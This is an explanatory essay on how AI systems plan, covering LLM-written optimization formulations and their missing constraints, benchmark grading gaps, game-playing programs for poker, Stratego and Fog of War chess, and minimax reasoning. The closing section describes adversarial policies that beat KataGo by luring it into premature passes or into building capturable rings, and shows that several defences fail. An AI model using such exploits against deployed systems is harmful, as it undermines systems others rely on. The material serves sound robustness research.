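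Telling the models exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered 72 per cent of the loss on average. As in the games with hidden rules, most of the difficulty lay in working out the situation. Models that noticed the change did not always adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized it in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78 per cent and Grok in only 47 per cent. The weaker models more often repeated what had just failed.

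Reasoning for longer between actions helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 42 to 62 per cent, although Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium reasoning setting. The GPT-5.4-mini result counts against the strong version of the bottleneck argument, because the model improved without any change to the environment.

Training on altered tasks also helped. Ordinary training raised a small model's success rate from 36 to 57 per cent on the original tasks, but only from 7 to 11 per cent on the altered ones. When half of the training tasks contained broken assumptions, success on new altered tasks reached 29 per cent. It rose to 38 per cent when the model also had to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing. Training can therefore improve a model's ability to adapt, at least to changes of this kind.

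An agent can usually detect such changes quickly. If it tries to write to a locked folder, it gets an error message within a second and can try something else. But if the firm's rival quietly signs exclusive contracts with the best local couriers, the firm may see only slow deliveries and disappointing sales for months, with several possible explanations for both.

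## Writing the model down from a description

An agent doesn't have to discover everything by acting, because someone who knows the situation can often describe it in words. The remaining task is to turn the description into variables, constraints and an objective that a solver can use. Operations researchers, who do this professionally, call the result a formulation, and large language models can now attempt to write one. Writing a formulation should be the easiest part of model specification to automate, since the description already contains the facts and nobody has to wait for customers or rivals to react.

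### One missing constraint

Suppose the delivery firm asks a language model to plan today's deliveries to four outlying villages. The round trips take 5, 4, 4 and 3 hours, and each van costs 150 a day with its driver. Let $x_{jk}$ be 1 if van $k$ serves village $j$, and let $y_k$ be 1 if van $k$ goes out at all. The language model writes

$$\min\; 150\sum_k y_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k x_{jk} = 1 \ \text{for every village } j, \qquad x_{jk} \le y_k, \qquad x_{jk},\, y_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

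Every village gets a delivery, and the firm pays for every van it uses. The solver returns a plan that costs 150 and proves that no plan is cheaper. In this plan, one driver makes all four trips and spends 16 hours driving.

Nobody mentioned drivers' rest in the request, because everyone at the firm takes it for granted. If drivers may drive for at most nine hours a day, the formulation needs one more line, in which $t_j$ is the length of the trip to village $j$:

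$$\sum_j t_j\,x_{jk} \le 9 \ \text{for every van } k.$$

The best plan now uses two vans, one for nine hours and one for seven, and costs 300. The solver's first proof was valid, but the model it was given didn't match the firm's problem.

*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong formulations often omit constraints that the description never states. In its example, GPT-4o-mini had to maximise the flow of water through a network of reservoirs, and left out the rule that as much water must leave each intermediate reservoir as enters it. GPT-4o-mini included the rule when it was asked to name the type of problem first, so it evidently had the knowledge but had failed to apply it.

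Their system compares each formulation with the standard one for its type and has another language model look for absurdities in the solution. It averaged 64 per cent accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 33 per cent for ordinary prompting. A check like this could well catch a 16-hour shift, but it couldn't detect that a customer locks the gate at noon unless somebody had written that down.

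### Where the errors are

In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated problems of ten standard types at increasing levels of difficulty to find out which part of a formulation causes the most trouble. They first confirmed that using a solver helps. On the hardest problems that asked for the shortest tour through a set of cities, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the best tour 2 per cent of the time when it reasoned in text alone and 80 per cent of the time when it wrote code for a solver.

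The researchers then altered the problems in three ways and tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on them. DeepSeek's accuracy changed little when they made the wording more convoluted or added a constant to the objective. It fell substantially when they added a few simple constraints, such as a rule that the tour must use exactly one of two given roads, even though these hardly change the mathematical difficulty. The paper concludes that formulating constraints is the primary bottleneck once a solver does the computing, and suggests that language models rely on the textbook versions of problems they have seen in training.

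The conclusion about constraints is well supported, but the comparison with the objective is weak. Adding a constant changes the length of every tour by the same amount, so the best tour stays the same. The test gives little evidence about whether a language model can work out what a firm should be optimising.

Wrong formulations also tend to be mostly correct. In *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 wrong formulations from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found errors in a third of the parts (variables, constraints and objectives) on average. This makes repair easier once someone has found the fault, but a single fault can still produce a schedule that keeps a driver on the road for 16 hours.

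### Code that runs and formulations that are correct

A solver reports an error if the code is broken or the constraints contradict one another, but it can't detect that a constraint is missing. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters, using 190 problems in which a retailer decides what to order and when. A typical problem has three to five products, four to eight periods and 10 to 30 constraints that affect one another. For instance, short shelf lives limit how early the retailer can order, while slow suppliers force it to order early.

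A formulation counted as correct if its best value came within 0.01 per cent of the reference answer (1 per cent for one group of problems). The researchers tested each language model with a plain request, then with a prompt that made it list the parts of the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and check it, and finally with their full system, which also repairs faulty code.

| | Code returns a solution | Formulation correct |
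|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, plain request | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| with the four-step prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% |
| with the full system | 100.0% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain request | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| with the four-step prompt | 53.2% | 3.7% |
| with the full system | 97.4% | 5.8% |

When the researchers accepted any answer within 1 per cent, the scores for the plain request rose only to 26.8 and 3.7 per cent, so rounding doesn't explain the gap. Some mistakes were basic. Language models often counted shelf life backwards, for example, so fresh stock expired at once. Three smaller language models got none of the problems right by the strict standard.

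The full system includes a test for missing constraints, which changes a number in the problem drastically and solves it again. If the firm's description mentions the nine-hour limit, the test cuts it to about half a minute. A formulation that includes the limit then has no solution, so if the solver returns the same plan as before, the limit is missing. The test doesn't require a known correct answer, but a language model has to pick the constraints to test from the description, so a limit that nobody mentioned may never be tested.

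Claude's accuracy rose from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent, and the breakdown in *ReLoop* shows that the four-step prompt produced the entire gain. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly credits this test. The test did raise Claude's accuracy from 75.4 to 79.8 per cent on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of simpler problems in which missing constraints were isolated faults. In the retail problems, Claude more often wrote a consistent formulation of the wrong problem, and such a formulation responds to the test's changes much as a correct one would.

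### When the right number hides a wrong formulation

Most of these benchmarks compare only the best value the solver finds. A missing constraint doesn't change that value if the best plan without the constraint obeys it anyway. Suppose the firm's four trips take two hours each on a quiet day. One driver can then make all of them in eight hours, so the best plan costs 150 with or without the nine-hour limit. A benchmark that used this day would mark the faulty formulation as correct.

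Peran and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a language model's formulation could match the optimal value exactly while including only half of the required constraints. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling* addresses this by comparing the formulations themselves. It represents each one as a graph and checks whether two graphs have the same structure, which still requires a correct formulation to compare with.

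The answer keys have errors too. The survey reports errors in 15 to 54 per cent of answers, depending on the benchmark, and so treats published scores as upper limits. But scores can also be too low, because a wrong key can cause a correct formulation to be marked wrong. The retail problems are less likely to have such errors, since people wrote and checked the reference formulations by hand.

Another precaution, proposed in *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, is to have the language model write several formulations, because no single one is guaranteed to be reliable. As with planning over an ensemble of models, this doesn't help if every formulation omits drivers' rest.

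### Data that need work

Real descriptions seldom come with every number ready to use. The firm may have distances and average speeds in one table and loading times in another, and somebody has to calculate how long each trip takes. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) rewrote existing benchmark problems to include this kind of work while keeping the correct answers the same. In some versions the language model had to derive a number, such as profit from revenue and expenses, and in others it had to predict one from at least seven past observations. They also added plausible but irrelevant columns.

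On one set of textbook problems, graded from 0 to 1 with partial credit for near misses, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.72 when the text contained all the numbers. It scored 0.71 when the numbers were in separate tables, 0.55 when it had to derive some of them, and 0.38 when the tables also held irrelevant data. Irrelevant columns barely lowered scores until the researchers made them closer in meaning to the relevant ones.

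Part of this drop may come from trouble with the programming language rather than with modelling. The language models had to write in AMPL, a specialised language for optimization, and any program that failed to run scored zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero even on a sample of the simplest versions, probably because it had trouble with AMPL. But every version required AMPL, so the language can't easily explain why Claude's score fell by half.

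### Correct but slow

Formulations that give the right answer can differ greatly in how long they take to solve. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 561 tasks, each with an ordinary formulation and an expert one for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 91.3 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 79.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 78.8 per cent. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 programs, but 338 of these had the wrong value.

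In total, the correct programs took about half as much solver time as the ordinary formulations, but 1.5 to 2 times as much as the expert ones. In one task, blocks of production shared a limited supply of labor. GPT-5.5 described every way of running every block, while the expert put a price on labor, much like a Soviet shadow price, and needed only one more variable per block. GPT-5.5's version took the solver about 236 times as long. But among correct programs with fewer variables and constraints than the expert's, 61 per cent took longer to solve.

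Specification and search are therefore less separate than the bottleneck argument implies. Two formulations can describe the same problem perfectly while only one exposes structure that the solver can exploit, so a better modeller also makes the search easier.

### Have newer language models closed the gap?

On ordinary tasks, language models have nearly solved the problem of writing a solver's model from a description, with a score of 91 per cent. They also wrote their code quickly, with median waiting times between 14 seconds and four minutes.

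Progress on harder problems is less certain. On IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems, *Opt-Verifier* reports 36 per cent accuracy for OpenAI's o1, and *ReLoop* reports 66 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The survey estimates that up to 54 per cent of the benchmark's answers were wrong. Claude could hardly have matched 66 per cent of the answers if that many were wrong, so the two papers may have used different versions of the benchmark, which could account for some of the rise.

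Claude's scores also differ more from one benchmark to another than the leading language models' scores differ from each other on any single benchmark. Claude solved 79 per cent of the tasks in the September 2026 comparison and 23 per cent of the retail problems. All the language models in these experiments are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the scores for interlocking constraints probably understate what current systems can do, though it is unclear by how much.

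### Planners and games written as code

Researchers in automated planning have moved in the same direction. Early attempts asked a language model for a complete plan, or consulted it at every step of a search, which was slow and unreliable. Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that the language model should instead write a planner once, which people can then check and run on many problems with little computation.

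Katz and colleagues describe three ways for a language model to turn a description of a problem into code. It can write the parts of a search program, such as a function that lists the states reachable from the current one and a test for whether the goal has been met. It can write the problem in PDDL, a standard planning language in which each action has preconditions and effects, and leave the search to an existing planner. Or it can write a policy directly, as a program that chooses an action in each state. A PDDL description can also omit a constraint. If the action "drive to village" lacks the precondition that the driver is rested, the planner can send out an exhausted driver. Katz and colleagues note that most systems that generate PDDL check its grammar but rarely look for missing preconditions.

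For games, the language model writes a simulator, often called a code world model. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the rules of a game in English and records of a few games played at random. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next position and scores the result. The system tested this program against every recorded move and returned any errors to the model to fix. A tree search then used the finished program to choose moves. They tested the method on ten games, four of them invented for the experiment. In nine of the ten, it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves.

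The search can only be as good as the simulator. *ReLoop* found code that ran but solved the wrong problem, and *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a simulator can pass every test and still be wrong about something important. The experiment used a small war game in which the side with more pieces wins if time runs out. This rule decided 2.5 per cent of games between random players, but about half of those between competent ones. GPT-5.4 wrote a simulator from a description that left the rule out. When the random test games happened not to trigger the rule, the simulator got a perfect score.

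A player with the same gap in its rules won 40.4 per cent of 4,800 games against an opponent that used the true rules, counting draws as half. When both players used the true rules, the figure was 49.5 per cent. Yet the faulty simulator was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions that came up in the search.

If $c$ is the loss in play, $q$ the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule, and $N$ the number of random test games, the expected harm from a fault that the tests miss is

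$$c\,(1-q)^N.$$

With $q$ at 2.5 per cent, 20 test games would miss the rule 60 per cent of the time, and 200 games less than 1 per cent. If a rule comes up in one random game in 10,000, even 200 games would miss it 98 per cent of the time. A good planner may still often reach situations where the rule applies, because it chooses moves that its model predicts will lead to a win.

Testing the simulator on games between strong players finds such faults much sooner. In another small game, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner exposed an error that had made the player lose every time. But this planner used the true rules, and a firm modeling its rival has no true rules to test against.

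Showing the language models examples of the missing rule in action didn't help them either. In every version of the experiment, they translated the rules they were given but failed to infer the missing one. This limit may not apply to newer systems, since the best programs on ARC-AGI-3 worked out whole sets of rules by playing.

### Who decides which facts matter?

All these tests begin after someone has decided what belongs in the description. The retail problems state every cost, shelf life and delivery time. *NLData2Opt* comes closest to testing the choice of relevant facts, but the right columns are always in the tables, among a limited number of wrong ones. Similarly, Katz and colleagues write that earlier work on planning assumes the features of the state are known, and that current language models have difficulty inferring them.

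The limit comes partly from how benchmarks work. Designers need a reference formulation to mark answers as right or wrong, and they must decide which facts are relevant before they can write one.

Language models can supply some unstated facts from general knowledge, as GPT-4o-mini did once it had recognised the reservoir problem. Given the firm's plans for entering a new city, a model might likewise generate questions about parking rules, the local price of warehouse space, or even whether the council has discussed a ban on vans. But the firm's rival has not published its finances or how it would respond to a newcomer, so the firm could not include either in a description written today.

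## Hidden information under known rules

The planner can't see the rival's finances, but it can still work with a hidden fact if it can list the possible answers. It gives each answer a probability based on everything observed so far, and this distribution is called a belief. Poker players form beliefs about each other's cards. In the past decade, programs have overtaken the best people at poker and then at games that hide far more. Hidden information alone therefore no longer prevents superhuman play, though all of these games had written rules.

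### When to bluff

A small betting game shows what hidden information changes. The pot holds 1. Ann is dealt a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, and only she can see it. She can check or bet 1. If she checks, the winner takes the pot. If she bets, Bob can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in 1 himself, in which case the winner takes everything.

Ann should always bet a winning hand, because at worst Bob folds and she gets the pot she would have won anyway. A losing hand is harder to play. If she never bluffs, Bob can fold whenever she bets, and if she always bluffs, he can call every time. She averages 0.5 a round in both cases.

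She does better by mixing. Let $b$ be the share of her losing hands on which she bluffs. Bluffs then make up $b/(1+b)$ of her bets. Calling a bluff earns Bob 2 (the pot and her bet), calling a winning hand costs him 1, and folding earns him nothing. Calling and folding are equally good for him when

$$2\cdot\frac{b}{1+b} - \frac{1}{1+b} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \tfrac12.$$

Bob would gain by always calling if Ann bluffed at a rate above one half, and by always folding if she bluffed at a lower rate. At exactly one half, neither strategy helps him, and her average rises to 0.75.

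The same reasoning gives Bob's policy. If he calls with probability $c$, a bluff earns Ann 1 when he folds and costs her 1 when he calls, while checking a losing hand earns nothing. Bluffing and checking are equally good for her when

$$(1-c) - c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \tfrac12.$$

These two policies form an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game with exactly opposed interests, each side's equilibrium strategy also guarantees it at least its average equilibrium payoff against any opponent.

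Suppose Ann has a losing hand and bets. If she bets all her winning hands, the bluff breaks even. But if she checks half of her winning hands, half of her bets are bluffs, Bob should always call, and the same bet loses 1. Her hand, the pot and the bet are the same in both cases, and the only difference is what she would have done with a hand she doesn't hold. In chess, by contrast, the best move depends only on the position on the board. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, identify this dependence on what players would otherwise have done as the reason imperfect-information games have been so hard for AI.

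Hidden information also breaks the kind of search that chess programs use, which starts from the current position and ignores how the players got there. Suppose Bob's program starts its search from Ann's bet and assumes that a third of her bets will always be bluffs, which is the correct share at equilibrium. Calling and folding then look equally good, so the search could return "always fold". Ann can then win every pot by bluffing whenever she has a weak hand. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) work through the same failure in a coin-matching game in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*.

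### What the hardness theorems cover

Hidden information makes planning harder even without an opponent. An agent that sees the full state can choose its action from that state alone, but one that sees only part of it may need its whole history of actions and observations. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion such histories after 20 steps.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) report in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best plan for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when some information is hidden. This places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. SAT is no harder and probably much easier. The known exact methods for finding the best plan take exponential time in the worst case.

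The problem is undecidable in general when the number of steps is unlimited, so no program can solve every case. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains this intuitively by noting that there can be infinitely many beliefs about a finite set of states. A program searching for a plan to reach a goal will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise may search forever.

The third case involves several agents who share a goal but see different things and can't pool what they see. Bernstein's team proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. It is therefore certain that no method solves it in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The proof encodes a huge tiling problem as a short task. Forty coin flips pick two squares on a board of 1,024 by 1,024. Each agent sees only its own square and names a tile to put there, and both lose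 a point if the two tiles could not belong to one correctly tiled board. To be sure of never losing a point, the agents need to agree in advance on a correct tiling of the whole board, which has about a million squares.

That task arises only in proofs. These theorems, like the one about SAT, concern the hardest problems of a given form, and *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes that practical methods had already had some success despite them. Theorists have since looked for conditions that make planning easier. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) assumes that the planner can guess the true state from its latest observation with at least some fixed probability, whatever that state is. If the probability is one fifth, the chance of at least one correct guess in the last 21 steps is 99 per cent. The planner never learns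 which guess was correct, but it can plan almost as well as with the full record by keeping a short recent history and probabilities for when the last correct guess occurred. The running time then grows only a little faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

This helps to explain why some hidden-information problems are manageable, but it doesn't explain the game programs' success. The theorem covers a single planner without an opponent, and its guarantee is useless when one observation reveals almost nothing about the full state, as in Stratego. Like SAT solvers, the programs succeeded on problems for which there was no such theoretical guarantee.

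### From poker to Stratego

Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Their next program, Pluribus, did the same in the six-player game in 2019. Both avoided relying on a fixed belief about the hidden cards by working out what a player should do with each hand they might hold, given the public cards and bets.

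The computing resources this method needs grow with the number of possible hands. A hold'em player holds one of 1,326 possible hands, and two players' hands together allow about 1.6 million combinations, which fit easily in a computer's memory. Pluribus also relied on shortcuts that work only in poker, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026).

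In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 ranked pieces on a ten-by-ten board. The opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights another piece. A player wins by capturing the enemy's flag. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, so no program can work through them all as Libratus did with poker hands.

DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself and used no search. DeepMind (2022) announced that the program had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues think this ranking overstates its strength. They write that most strong players had left the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program whose weaknesses they could safely probe from game to game. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost most of its games against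 the highest-ranked players it met.

### How Ataraxos plays

Ataraxos, the program that Sokota's team built, is the first to play Stratego better than any person. It has three parts.

The first is a pair of neural networks, one for arranging the pieces and one for moving them, which learn by self-play from random beginnings. Plain self-play tends to cycle in games with bluffing. In the game above, if Bob folds too often, Ann learns to bluff every time. Bob then learns to call every time, so Ann stops bluffing and Bob goes back to folding, and neither settles at one half. Regularization damps these swings, in this case by penalizing play that strays too far from random.

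The team's main innovation was to match the strength of this penalty to the size of each learning step. Both start large, so the networks improve quickly without swinging wildly, and both shrink together as training continues. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then lost the randomness in its play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

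The second part is a belief network. Self-play records the identity of every hidden piece, so the researchers could train this network to predict the opponent's pieces from what a player can see. The network generates plausible arrangements, the likelier ones more often, rather than listing $10^{33}$ of them.

The third part is a search before each move. The belief network supplies sample arrangements, and the program plays out its candidate moves from each one, using its own move network for both sides. It runs 1,000 of these trials, each looking 40 moves ahead, in a little over a second. It then uses the averaged results to take one more small learning step, which applies only to the current move.

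This search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 on the team's scale. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the move network's own choices, the rating fell to 1733, far below its rating without search. They attribute the drop to the search fitting quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. So search did harm here because the program's model of the other player was faulty, even though it had every rule of Stratego right.

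The team tested Ataraxos over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and earned $100 for each win, so he had good reason to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

Training took 163 million games and cost less than 8,000 dollars. The team estimates that DeepNash's training would have cost at least 3 million dollars at similar prices. A lack of computing power evidently had not kept earlier programs from beating the top players.

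### Partners, fog and armies

The same methods worked in games with quite different structures. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own and may exchange only limited hints. It belongs to the class of problems that Bernstein and colleagues proved NEXP-complete. Teams of Ataraxos players averaged between 24.4 and 24.9 points out of 25, depending on the number of players, and set a record in every version.

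In *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, two players cooperate against a third without seeing each other's cards. Ataraxos beat the two strongest earlier programs at this game but did not play human champions. It did beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

Zhang and Sandholm's program Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the opponent's king. A player may have to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. The poker methods would also have to consider every position the opponent might think possible, every position the opponent might think the player thinks possible, and so on, which can come to $10^{18}$ positions.

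Obscuro cuts this chain short. It keeps a full list of the positions consistent with what it has seen and picks at most a few hundred of them at random. It then ignores a position if it knows that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. It builds a small game from the remaining positions, then alternates between computing an approximate equilibrium and extending the most relevant lines of play until time runs out. The shortcut isn't always sound in theory, but Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4 on ordinary consumer hardware.

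More search time helped Obscuro at every time limit tested, though less and less. Against a version with half its time, it scored 56.4 per cent with an eighth of a second per move and 52.3 per cent with 16 seconds.

Generals.io is an online war game in which two players grow armies, spread over a map and try to capture each other's base. They move at the same time and see only the area around their own territory, along with each side's total land and troops. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever, beat another top player 32 to 18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during its two months on the public site.

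This agent has no separate belief network, but one part of its neural network seems to do a similar job. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and checked which one this part attended to most. After the armies had met but before the agent had seen the enemy's base, that patch contained the base 32 per cent of the time and was within one patch of it 79 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give about 2 and 12 per cent.

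### What the simulators supplied

Sokota and colleagues conclude only that practical AI is now within reach for many strategic problems for which "fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A simulator is a program that plays out the consequences of actions using little computation and can be restarted as often as needed.

The Ataraxos team wrote a Stratego simulator that executes millions of moves a second. If a game takes a person half an hour, the 163 million training games amount to more than 9,000 years of play. The simulator also revealed every hidden piece, which gave the belief network the correct answers it needed to learn from. The search uses the simulator before every move, because it can set up any position with any hidden arrangement.

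Obscuro needed no practice games of its own because it relies entirely on search during play. It used the rules to list every position consistent with its observations, then evaluated those positions with Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess. Stockfish's evaluations mattered a good deal, as the full Obscuro scored 82 per cent against a version that used a crude substitute for them.

Straka's team built a simulator that can run more than 40 million turns a second on one processor, equal to about eight months of play at the website's normal pace. The simulator also let them change the distance between the bases. On a full-size map, a beginner moving at random almost never finds the enemy's base, so it gets no wins to learn from. The team therefore started with the bases a few squares apart and moved them further away as the agent improved. To check the simulator, they replayed 10,000 real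 games in it, and it matched the website's own record on every square at every turn.

All three programs also used the rules to simulate their opponents. The opponent has a known list of moves and wants to win, so a program can simulate it by playing both sides. Hanabi is much the same, because every teammate was another copy of the program.

### A negotiation and a war

The Stratego team hopes its methods will eventually help people in business negotiations, cybersecurity and military planning (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Suppose the delivery firm decides to enter its new city by buying a local courier company and has to negotiate with the owner. The table compares what the simulator provided in the games with what the firm would have in the negotiation and what a general would have in a war.

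| The simulator provided | Buying the courier company | Fighting a war |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of what might be hidden | Debts and rival offers are easy to list, but the owner may have a reason to sell that nobody has thought of | Troop numbers are easy to list, new weapons and secret agreements are not |
| The result of every move | Nobody knows how the owner will take a low first offer | Engineers can calculate a missile's range, but not whether an attack will make a government give in |
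| The hidden truth, for training beliefs | The owner may never reveal the lowest acceptable price | Some of it emerges from archives, often decades later |
| Millions of attempts | One | Very few, and no two alike |
| A stand-in for the other side | An owner whose goals the firm has to guess, and who may also want the deal to succeed | Governments, allies and civilians with differing goals |

Substitutes exist for most of this. The firm could study records of past sales, have an employee play the owner, or have a language model play the owner thousands of times. Armies hold exercises, run war games and build computer models of combat. These substitutes can be useful, and the language model would be fast, but their accuracy is hard to check. The firm can't replay 10,000 earlier negotiations with this owner to see whether the imitation behaves as the owner did. If the imitation gives in too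 easily, a program that trains against it will learn to make low offers, and the real owner may walk away.

Past deals are also poor training data for beliefs about a seller's hidden information. A record shows the price the seller accepted, but rarely the lowest price the seller would have accepted, which is what the buyer wants to predict.

The number of hidden possibilities is therefore a poor measure of how hard a strategic problem is for a machine. Ataraxos could handle $10^{33}$ arrangements because they all used the same 40 pieces, whose types and powers are in the rules. If an opponent could add a piece of a kind that the rules don't mention, the belief network would never generate an arrangement that included it. A firm estimating its rival's finances may have far fewer possibilities to consider than a Stratego player, but it can still leave out the true one.

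Stratego and poker weaken one reason for thinking that solvers would fail at the firm's problem, which is that the rival might use deception, such as leasing a warehouse only to mislead the firm. Unlike chess, these games offer evidence on how machines handle deception. If the firm knew what such a lease costs and what the rival could gain from it, a program could work out how often the rival should bluff and how often the firm should believe it, as with Ann and Bob.

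Of the uses the Stratego team hopes for, cybersecurity probably comes closest to meeting the team's condition. An attacker or defender can often copy the software, run it on a private machine, and reset it after each failed attempt. The copy follows the same rules as the original because it is the same program. But it doesn't include the people who run the real system, who may notice an intrusion and disconnect the network.

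## Opponents who adapt

A program that learned by playing copies of itself eventually meets other opponents, who may study it and change how they play. In two-player games with exactly opposed interests, no opponent can exploit the right strategy. This protection mostly disappears in other games, and even where it is possible, programs much stronger than any person have turned out to lack it.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

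In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each turn a coin to heads or tails and show it at the same time. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If Ann shows heads with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, her average winnings per round are

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

At $p = \tfrac12$ this is zero whatever Bob does, even if he knows her strategy. At $p = 0.6$ he can make her lose 0.2 a round on average by always showing tails.

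John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has such a strategy. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' ways of mixing their moves, and $u$ is Ann's average payoff, then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

The left side is what Ann can guarantee herself if Bob knows her mix and makes his best reply. The right side is what Bob can limit her to if she knows his mix. Because the two are equal, Ann can get this amount without predicting Bob's strategy. Solvers can find her safe mix by linear programming whenever the game is small enough to write out.

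A fifty-fifty mix keeps Ann safe, but it doesn't let her gain from Bob's mistakes. If he shows heads 70 per cent of the time, she could win an average of 0.4 a round by always showing heads, while the mix still earns her nothing. But if she always shows heads, she loses 1 a round once Bob notices and switches to tails, or if he was only setting a trap. Showing heads 60 per cent of the time is a compromise that earns 0.08 a round against Bob's current play and loses at most 0.2 a round on average if he changes it.

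Programs can learn to make this trade. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The agent won much more from deliberately flawed players and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies, but it played only two very small versions of poker.

Only the exact equilibrium strategy has this guarantee, and nobody can compute that strategy for a game as large as Go. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short by how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In matching pennies, the strategy $p = 0.6$ has an exploitability of 0.2. In Go, researchers can only train an attacker and see how often it wins, which gives a lower bound on the exploitability.

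### Beating superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the usual target, is a free Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that most experts had expected Shin to lose even with the head start.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program started from random play and faced a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would look for weaknesses instead of imitating its opponent. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could give that network any position and read the output, but couldn't look inside it. Because a beginner would lose every game to KataGo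 at full strength, the program first played early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The second attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

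People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with a ring in progress, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But Wang's team trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. The table gives the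 win rates of attackers trained against each version. KataGo becomes superhuman at roughly 64 search steps per move.

| Version under attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, practised on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
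| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million search steps per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

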